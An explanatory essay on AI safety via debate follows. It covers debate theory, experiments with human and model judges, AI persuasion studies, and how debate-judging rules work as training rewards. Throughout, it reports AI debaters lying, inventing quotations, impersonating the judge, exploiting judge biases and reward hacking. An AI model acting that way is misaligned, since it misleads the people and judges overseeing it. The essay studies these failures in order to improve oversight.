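Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice says that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has no time to count them. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 170. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Alice's opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

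Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge working alone can answer only questions she can solve in a reasonable time. If a system proposes answers for her to check, she can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. A debate of two statements lets her answer still more questions. If *H* is the judge, *q* the question, *x* Alice's statement and *y* Bob's reply, Alice wins when ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some statement of hers convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, debate covers every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes,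 and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A judging program that saw six randomly chosen pixels of a picture named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When two players took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the program was right 88.9 per cent of the time. The dishonest player had to name its digit at the start. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent, so much of the gain came from holding the dishonest player to one answer.

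The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues differs from a tournament in two rules. First, the systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend something false. Second, a debater can win by exposing a single misleading point, even if it ignores everything else the opponent said. In policy debate, by contrast, a team can lose by leaving one argument unanswered. Under the proposal, a system gains less by making more points than its opponent has time to answer, because each extra point could turn out to be false.

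### Where honest play can lose

For the honest answer to win, several things have to hold at once.

| What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The judge gets the last disputed step right | She favours what she already believed, or the step uses concepts she doesn't understand |
| She can follow the whole debate | Each statement is clear on its own, but there are a hundred of them |
| The systems can show her the decisive evidence | The answer depends on something like a coin toss that she can't see |
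| The systems are about equally strong | One makes false claims that the other can't refute |
| One system's gain is the other's loss | Both find a way to win, for example by tampering with the scoring program |
| Training settles on honest play | Both learn to be honest and forget how to catch lies, and then one starts lying again |
| An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument | The flaw is somewhere among many difficult steps, and neither system knows where |

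Some of these problems have obvious remedies. Having a model debate a copy of itself makes the two sides equally strong, and Irving and colleagues suggest that majority votes, better instructions and practice might reduce the judge's bias. They admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous", but they think rewarding both systems when both seem honest would be worse, because the systems could agree on the same falsehood.

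The last row of the table describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which the AI researcher Beth Barnes reported from experiments in 2020. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of a hundred steps, all hard to check and only one of them wrong. Bob may be able to tell that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. If Bob has to choose one step to challenge, it will pick the bad one about one time in a hundred. The judge can't solve this by ruling against every long and difficult argument, because some of them are correct. A policy debater who faces seven quick objections could usually answer them all with more time, but Bob might need an impossible amount of computing to find the bad step.

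A related weakness of the 2018 theory is that it let the honest system do an exponentially large amount of computing, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest system can win with a moderate amount, even if its opponent uses exponentially more. But the systems then have to write out a complete argument that a human could check at any point, so they lose the advantage of examining only the disputed part.

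The 2025 proposal keeps the short debate and changes what each system has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the two roles prover and estimator:

1. The prover, Alice, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
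4. The two debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

Bob no longer has to find the bad step. It can give each of the hundred steps a 99 per cent probability, and Alice then has to show that one of those figures is wrong. Alice can't do this because it can't find the bad step either. If the steps were independent, the chance that all hundred were true would be about 37 per cent, so the argument fails.

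A correct argument that needs all hundred steps to be true would also fail in this way. The theory therefore requires the prover to have at least one stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Given such an argument, an honest prover can beat any estimator. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, with a similar amount of computing, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims in order to reject false ones. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in how the original main theorem defined stability.

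### Experiments with an answer key

No one finds out whether a tournament's judges were right, so Eric Barnes could measure only how often his expert and novice panels agreed. In most AI debate experiments, the researchers know the right answer but the judge doesn't, and they report how often the judge chooses it.

This also changes the judge's goal. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) scored a judge by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds she asked for. After two extra rounds, a judge who was 80 per cent sure of the right answer scored about −0.42, and one who was 80 per cent sure of the wrong answer scored about −2.42. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The debaters were therefore competing to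 persuade, as at a tournament, while the judge was trying to be right.

A BP judge has to ignore a private suspicion that a speaker is making something up, but the judges in Michael's study could act on it. They weren't told to punish lies, yet they usually decided against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. At least one debater arguing for the right answer lied because they thought it was the best way to win.

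Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, with a bonus whenever a judge believed them. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the passage. They were more accurate when they saw short extracts the writers had picked from it, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. This may have been because the writers had not replied to each other, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that judges still did about as well without the arguments.

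Michael and colleagues changed the design so that judges couldn't see the story, debaters could show them verified quotations, and each judge decided when to end the debate. Twelve of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, belonged to New York University's debate team. In the debates between humans, judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time.

### The adviser who argues alone

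A figure like 84 per cent doesn't by itself show that debate helped, because a judge might learn just as much from one well-informed speaker. Michael and colleagues therefore ran a control condition called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser tries to persuade the judge of its assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. If it always succeeded, judges would be right exactly half the time.

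Consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training will favour answers that merely sound true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

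The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on QuALITY questions when the judges couldn't read the story. Almost all of Michael's judges began close to 50 per cent, as they would if they were guessing.

| Experiment | Debate | Lone adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers and judges | 84 | 74 | about 50 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 speakers, human judges | 78 | 80 | about 50 |
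| Khan and colleagues, AI speakers, human judges | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI speakers and judges | 76 | 54 | 48 |

Human advisers with the wrong answer fooled Michael's judges 40 per cent of the time. In other sessions the adviser was GPT-4, which lied so badly that judges were right more often when it had the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it had the right one (74 per cent). This helps explain why adding an opponent made no difference in the GPT-4 sessions. In 46 per cent of the mistakes judges made in human debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round. Judges of human advisers usually went wrong because the adviser kept the key evidence from them.

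Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested what happens when speakers become more persuasive, as a reward for winning would make them. They had one model write up to sixteen versions of each argument and another choose the one a judge would probably like best. They measured persuasiveness by how often judges sided with a speaker, whether or not the speaker was right. In debates, more persuasive speakers made judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. When judges heard from only one adviser, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

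This is good evidence against the simplest charge of sophistry, that any reward for persuading must lead listeners away from the truth. But the result depends heavily on the set-up. The stories contained the answers, and a tool marked whether each quotation was genuine, so debaters gained nothing by inventing passages. BP debates have no such tool to check a speaker who invents, for example, a town that cut its bus routes.

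*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the adviser's answer at random. But on tasks where judges could see everything the debaters saw, they didn't consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters showing judges passages the judges couldn't otherwise read.

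Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate itself, as the 2018 proposal had suggested, rather than only having it choose among ready-made arguments. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained this way.

### Newer models as debaters and judges

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that debate helps only in some conditions, and two of them show what those conditions are.

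Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy is an unfairly weak comparison for debate when the adviser is forced to defend a wrong answer. In their experiment, one model solves a problem and argues for its own solution. In debate, a second model, the critic, also says whether it agrees. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect, and its labels could serve as rewards. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, with solutions that a computer could check.

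The critic improved the judge's labels in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to spotting correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. The critic helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution makes it more common, which is worse than missing a chance to reward a right one.

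Further rounds of rebuttal didn't help these judges. A competitive debater would find this odd, since much of a debate judge's work is tracking replies. This may be because a programming error is easy to verify once someone points it out. Elasky and colleagues measured only the judge's accuracy, so they can't say whether having to face rebuttals in training would make a model argue more carefully.

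Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, returned to human judges and chose subjects that many people start out wrong about. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three rounds of up to 100 words each. The judges answered before and after reading the debate.

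The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it, a larger improvement than chance would easily produce. With a lone adviser, the share barely changed (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). The percentages imply that only about ninety people judged the debates, and a group that size could quite easily reach 57.6 per cent by guessing. The debates therefore did more to dispel false beliefs than to give people reliable true ones.

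Reading the debates did not reliably help language models judge either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that might be due to chance. Panels helped people more than models. When human judges combined their answers in a weighted vote, their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion was riskier than voting. In panels of similar judges, dissenters who were right gave way more often than dissenters who were wrong. In mixed panels, dissenters who were wrong gave way more often. Similarly, a single colleague from another region could change a Worlds panel's view of an unfamiliar team.

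None of these judges' verdicts were used to train the debaters, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to exploit its judge. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026 that did train on verdicts. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the trainers wanted) after debate training than after ordinary training with an AI's ratings. The two results are compatible, since debate training could reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Voudouris and colleagues showed theoretically that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

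### AI against debating champions

The 2018 research plan *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* discussed the debate proposal and raised the question of whether people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than them at persuasion and deception. This question matters more now that AI systems can out-persuade some of the best human debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions.

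The listeners were British residents taking part online. Each rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with one persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The San Francisco audience that heard Project Debater also gave its opinions before and after. Nobody told the listeners whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The debaters had voted on which policies to argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved listeners towards its side, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

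| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The coaching took about eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked and could read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No individual was clearly more persuasive than the AI was on average.

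The AI's advantage came from saying more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

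This doesn't mean that an AI would win the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), because nobody argued back in these conversations and nobody ranked the speeches. Under WUDC's manual, judges should give no credit for the number of arguments and should imagine a voter who isn't taken in by deception. Elite debaters moved real listeners only about one point more than the contest winners from the general public did, which is within the margin of error. Years of persuading debate judges seem to help only modestly in persuading strangers by text message.

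The study does expose a weakness in a standard based on an ordinary listener. Hackenburg's listeners mostly failed to recognize inaccurate claims, and a BP judge who has set her specialist knowledge aside knows little more than they did. She relies on an opponent to expose a plausible false fact, and has to give it some credit if nobody does. An opponent who faces 37 claims may have time to answer only a few. A speech could then include a dozen invented examples like the town that cut its bus routes, and most would go unanswered.

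Limits on length would help, but BP's limit is looser than the experiment's. A seven-minute speech at an ordinary pace is about a thousand words. In a typical conversation, the unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words and the limited one about 350. An AI in a BP round would therefore have room for far more claims than the limited AI, which matched the coached debaters.

When the researchers surveyed listeners again, most of them ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward based on listeners' opinions right after a speech would therefore give an AI system full credit for changes in opinion that mostly don't last.

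Since the policy statements had no correct answers, the study can't show whether the AI led people into error. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used questions with correct answers. When people weren't confident of their first answer, language models were as persuasive in arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Arguments for falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the right answer, and most people weren't confident. In a direct comparison, arguing for the truth helped the models less than it helped human persuaders.

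These results contradict the claim that lying is harder, but only for a speaker with no opponent, and the 2018 proposal always included an opponent. Khan's judges became less accurate as a lone adviser grew more persuasive, but more accurate as two opposing debaters did. Carro's experiment comes closest to testing that proposal with ordinary listeners and a recent model on both sides. Its debaters were limited to 100 words a turn, so it doesn't show what would happen if both sides could make claims as fast as Hackenburg's AI did.

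## Which adjudication rules suit an AI judge

Training a model on debate verdicts takes far more verdicts than people could give, so a developer would probably use another language model as the judge. That judge needs instructions, and the rules of competitive debating are a ready-made set. But tournament organisers wrote them for human judges and students, and some have different effects when the verdict is used as a reward.

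### How language models judge speeches and debates

In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues asked 23 models to rate 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. The speeches came from IBM's tests of Project Debater. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and computer programs produced the rest. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its topic.

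Some of the larger models agreed with individual human raters as closely as those raters agreed with each other. The smallest models did badly, and so did o3, one of the most advanced. The strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but scored them lower, especially those written by programs. For example, Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5 on average, nearly two points less than people did. For training, the ranking matters more than the level of the scores, because a model mainly learns from a reward which of its answers did better than the others.

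The five best judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. They may have been right, but no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so we can't tell. The comparison was also uneven because the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the preference. In BP debating, tidiness earns credit only if it makes the reasons easier to follow.

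Sternlicht and colleagues asked the models, like the human raters, to imagine sitting in the audience of a competitive debate. This role only partly matches the ordinary intelligent voter, because an audience member may have strong views on the topic and the models weren't told to set opinions or specialist knowledge aside. The models also judged one speech at a time, so they never had to track replies.

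Other researchers have used models to judge whole debates. *Debatrix* (2024) describes an early judge that works through a debate speech by speech, and its tests included real BP competition debates. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) used this method to compare the two sides on argument, sources and language. The study also used three experienced judges of Chinese competitive debating, and told them only that both sides had an equal burden of proof. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) gave the judge a list of criteria that included clarity, factuality, rebuttal, persuasiveness and conciseness. A BP judge would find it odd to mark factuality and conciseness separately, and the list doesn't describe the listener whom debaters should persuade.

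Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, tested their system against human-written cases in 20 simulated policy rounds. As judges, Gemini gave the system 85 per cent of the rounds, Claude 80 per cent and GPT-4.1 83 per cent. The judges mostly agreed on individual rounds. But *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a study of debates between models, reports that leading models agree as judges partly because they belong to the same families, and that accuracy estimated from their consensus did not reliably match the official scores. Three models could therefore prefer the same side for the same bad reason.

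Speaking order can affect both human and model judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a similar advantage for the first speaker when models discuss a question in turn. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), by contrast, models argued over whether a document was relevant to a search, and swapping the speaking order changed only 22 of 676 labels. The models had ended up agreeing on all 676, so these were probably the easier cases.

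Speech length can matter even more when the judge's verdict is used as the training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematical problems and, in a separate role, to criticise its own solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches kept growing, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long speeches. The researchers then limited criticisms to at most 150 words.

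### The imagined listener

BP judges imagine the ordinary intelligent voter so that the result doesn't depend on who is judging. A developer has a similar reason to want an open-minded judge on questions of value. If the judge model is biased toward lower taxes and its verdicts are the reward, the debaters will learn to argue as though everybody prefers lower taxes.

Limiting an AI judge to the voter's knowledge is harder to justify. A labour economist on a BP panel sets her expertise aside partly because the teams could just as easily have been assigned a historian. A model judge has the same knowledge in every debate, so ignoring it adds little fairness. Ignoring it also means the rewards will favour any falsehood that newspaper readers can't recognise.

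A description of the listener can also affect a model's verdicts more than the debate does. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a general belief about each topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, and then had it judge debates on related points.

| Belief given to the judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 79% |
| True | 91% | 93% |
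| False | 13% | 8% |

The voter has no such belief about the topic, but a model told to think like an ordinary person may still make mistakes it associates with ordinary people.

Giving an AI judge a human persona can also help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that models with human-like personas judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately than either models without personas or people. However, the personas didn't make the models' verdicts on debates more like people's. The models agreed with human judges 66 per cent of the time with a persona and 68 per cent without.

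A developer could therefore give an AI judge the voter's open mind about values and her demand that speakers explain terms such as "monopsony". But the judge would use its own knowledge of facts, which would conflict with the rule against intervening.

### Non-intervention and what a false claim earns

Human judges leave most objections to the debaters for two reasons. Teams can't answer an objection that occurs to a judge after the last speech, and students learn by exposing bad arguments themselves. The first reason matters less with AI debaters, because the judge can raise its objection during the debate and let both sides reply. The second still partly applies, because an AI debater in training also learns to expose bad arguments, but only the kinds it can catch often enough to be rewarded for trying.

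An example with invented numbers shows how non-intervention affects a reward. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a town abolished bus fares and then cut a quarter of its routes. The claim raises the debater's chance of winning by 0.20 if nobody catches it and lowers it by 0.10 if somebody does. Opponents catch it half the time.

| Who checks the claim | Goes unnoticed | Average change in the chance of winning |
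|---|---|---|
| Opponents only | 50% | 0.50 × 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.10 = +0.05 |
| Opponents, and a judge who catches half of what they miss | 25% | 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.10 = −0.025 |

If a win earns a reward of one and a loss earns nothing, these are also the average changes in reward. Training therefore makes such claims more common under non-intervention and rarer with the judge's help. If a claim gains *g* when unnoticed and loses *c* when caught, it lowers the average reward once the share that goes unnoticed falls below *c*/(*g* + *c*), which here is one third. Opponents already catch half, so the judge has to catch more than a third of the rest.

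These figures are relative to leaving the claim out. A false claim that gained 0.05 would still be a poor choice if the debater could use the same time for a true argument worth 0.08.

A more serious complication is that the debater can choose which false claims to make. Suppose half of all false claims are easy to check and are always caught, while the other half go unnoticed 50 per cent of the time. On average, only 25 per cent go unnoticed, so lying does not seem worthwhile. But the claims that are hard to check still gain the debater 0.05 each, and training will shift the debater towards them. A developer therefore needs to know how well the judge does on the kinds of claim that are hardest to check, such as examples from small towns or unpublished reports.

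### When the judge is wrong

A judge that corrects the debaters puts its own errors into the reward. Suppose an undisputed true claim adds 0.20 to a debater's reward when the judge accepts it and subtracts 0.10 when the judge wrongly rejects it. If the judge rejects one true claim in ten, a true claim still gains 0.17 on average. On a subject where the judge rejects eight in ten, a true claim loses 0.04 on average, so training teaches the debater to leave true claims out. An opponent who corrects a falsehood that the judge believes may also lose reward.

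Bias has the same effect as error. If the judge checks claims about the harms of immigration more strictly than claims about its benefits, the debaters will learn that claims about benefits are safer to make. A non-intervening judge can also be biased when it weighs one issue against another, but it can't reject an argument because of an objection that neither debater made. Bias is a greater danger with an AI judge than with human judges, because one model may judge every round.

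The experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that a judge who is free to check everything still needs an opponent to challenge the solver. When the solver argued alone, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 per cent of the way through training it did so in nearly every answer. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers.

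So a developer needs opposing debaters and a judge that intervenes within limits. The judge could object to factual claims but not to values, and only while the debaters could still answer. Each objection would need a source or a calculation. If the judge had neither, the claim would keep whatever credit it had earned. The developer could test the judge in each subject with claims already known to be true or false, and the judge would have to stop intervening in subjects where it rejected too many true ones.

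### Dropped arguments and doubtful claims

Many policy debate judges treat a dropped argument as true. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, gives a way to defend something like this rule. He sees academic debate as a procedure for testing truth and considers replying to objections an obligation of reasonable argument. Debaters may care only about winning, but a judge's standards can use that motive to expose falsehood. If an opponent who is trying to win has a fair chance to reply and doesn't, there is probably no good reply.

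AI debaters may not have a fair chance to answer every argument. Kenton's word limit applied to the critic but not to the first solution, so a critic with 150 words could face a very long argument. If the judge strictly treated dropped arguments as true, the critic would concede every step it had no room to mention. A debater would then gain by writing more steps, as a policy debater gains by speaking faster.

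*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a judge that rules on each challenge and the reply to it. The judge can find the challenge valid, find the reply valid, or leave the point unresolved. A developer could also class a dropped claim as unresolved until the judge has checked it or asked the opponent about it. Until then, the claim would get only the credit its own evidence deserved.

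A debater could also learn to exploit the unresolved category by ignoring its opponent's best objections. A debater should therefore lose any step its conclusion needs if it doesn't answer a direct challenge to that step. The rule would then penalize a debater less for ignoring one of fifty claims than for ignoring a direct challenge.

BP's low bar for doubtful claims would do little to improve a trained debater. Wild claims earn almost nothing, so the debater would soon stop making them but would keep making plausible false ones.

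BP judges also treat a more precise reason as a stronger one. A student who gives an exact figure has usually read it somewhere, but a language model can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one. An AI judge could therefore give an unsourced example no more credit than the general argument it illustrates, so that debaters gain nothing by inventing examples. For instance, saying that a named town cut a quarter of its routes would earn no more credit than explaining why councils cut services when money is short.

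Asking debaters for support is safer than having the judge credit only claims it thinks are probably true. The stricter rule would count against true but surprising claims, which a debater can support.

### Evidence rules

Policy debate's evidence rules best suit an AI judge, which can enforce them more thoroughly than people do. Tournament judges usually examine a source only when a team makes an accusation, because they don't have time to look up everything. Software can check every quotation in a debate in seconds.

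Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge often believed the critic, even though it could have checked the solver's text. Giving the solver a turn to reply improved the judge's verdicts, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic.

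A program that compares quotations with their sources makes few mistakes, so a developer can attach a heavy penalty to its findings. Suppose the debater in the earlier example supports its claim with an invented quotation and automatically loses if caught. For a debater with an even chance of winning, being caught now lowers that chance by 0.50 instead of 0.10. Making the claim then hurts the debater on average once more than 29 per cent of such inventions are caught, since 0.20/(0.20 + 0.50) is about 0.29. A judge should not use this penalty for claims it merely doubts, because debaters would then lose whole rounds for true but unpopular claims.

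Genuine quotations can still mislead. Every substantive claim by Roush's system had to trace back to a passage in a collection of more than three million that debaters had used at tournaments. Five coaches rated three of the system's arguments and three by people, and gave the system's summaries higher scores for matching their evidence (4.81 against 4.05 out of 5). But debaters had collected those passages to win rounds, so a passage may come from an author who was wrong. The judge would still have to ask how the author could know and whether other sources disagree.

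Just asking judges to look at the evidence may improve their verdicts. In the detective study by Liu and colleagues, readers whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. But better reasoners may be more likely to notice physical evidence, so this doesn't show that the instruction would help.

### Assigned sides

Tournament organisers assign sides so that no team can pick the easier one and students learn to argue for both. An AI tournament can be fairer by running every debate twice. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the arguments in each of their debates, which cancels any advantage of going first or second, even if no one knows which position has it. A developer could also make the two debaters exchange sides. If the judge favoured the same side both times, that would suggest that the side had the better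 case or that the judge was biased towards it, and people could investigate which.

On factual questions, though, assigning sides means that half of the training is practice in defending something false. Ethics Bowl teams choose their own positions, and Kenton's solver gave its own answer. But the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver lost, so it always gained by attacking. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real mistakes, while others had instructions to make the strongest case against the solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both kinds behaved the same way, so an instruction to be fair has little effect when the reward favours something else.

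Rewarding the critic for being right requires an answer key. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found that the critic learned to recognise correct solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Without an answer key, a developer could still combine a word limit with the reward that set the critic against the solver, since this worked for mathematics. On a question of value, such as whether parents should have to vaccinate their children, assigned sides do less harm because neither side has to defend a plain falsehood.

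Training a model against itself also hides any decline in honesty. If both sides learn to invent examples equally well, each still wins about half of its debates. A steady win rate therefore doesn't show that the debaters are honest, and only a check from outside the debate could reveal the decline.

### Panels and deliberation

Human panels correct for one judge's blind spots, as when a judge from another region explains an unfamiliar team's case. A panel of identical models has no such variety of background. Kenton and colleagues had the same judge assess each solution eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. This reduces random variation, but all eight votes can share the same mistake.

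Combining different models helps only sometimes. Sternlicht and colleagues found that a group of three weaker judges did slightly better than its members, while a group of strong judges did no better than its members. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of judges from three to seven made no clear difference to final accuracy.

Deliberation was worse than voting when the judges were copies of one model and had to agree. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49 per cent of the time after reading a debate and 44 per cent after reaching a consensus. Under pressure to agree, 54 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5 per cent of those in the majority. In a similar experiment, people didn't have to agree, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63 per cent after discussion.

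Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent with discussion. But Carro and colleagues had given about half of these judges false beliefs, so discussion had more errors to correct than it would in an ordinary panel.

BP panels discuss first and vote only if they can't agree. With AI judges, it is safer to record each judge's verdict before any discussion, as Eric Barnes did with his expert and novice panels, and to base the reward on those verdicts. The judges should come from different developers where possible. When they disagree, the developer training the model could send the debate to a person or leave it out of training, since forcing agreement would produce a reward that doesn't reflect how uncertain the verdict was.

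### Written reasons

Tournament judges explain their decisions so that teams can learn from them and challenge weak reasoning. A model trained only on an AI judge's verdicts learns nothing from the judge's explanations, so their main use is to help people inspect the judge.

Writing reasons may also improve the verdict a little. Most of the larger models in Sternlicht's study agreed slightly more with people when they had to justify a score before giving it, although some smaller models did worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models changed their preferences depending on which pair of answers they saw, and that writing out the criteria first substantially reduced this problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges of AI debates could use checklists covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, but they haven't tested this.

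A judge's reasons are useful to an inspector only if they show what the judge checked. Elasky and colleagues found that in the two pairs of models where a critic didn't help, the judge verified solutions much less often once the critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. A judge's explanation should therefore include which claims it tested, how it tested them and what it found. For example, it should include "I ran the critic's example and the program gave the wrong output" rather than "The critic raised serious doubts about the solution".

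The explanation can still be misleading, because a model may write plausible reasons that had little influence on its verdict. A developer could test this by removing the argument that the judge called decisive and asking the judge again. If it gave the same verdict with equal confidence, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

Policy debaters adapt to their judges' published paradigms. For an AI debater, reward hacking begins with adapting to a judge's known habits. A developer could keep some judges out of training and use them only to check the results. If the training judge's scores rose while the outside judges' scores fell, the debaters would probably be exploiting the training judge. Kenton and colleagues could check more rigorously because they had correct answers that they didn't use in the reward. A debate about free buses has no set of correct answers, so people would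 have to look up the towns the debaters cite.
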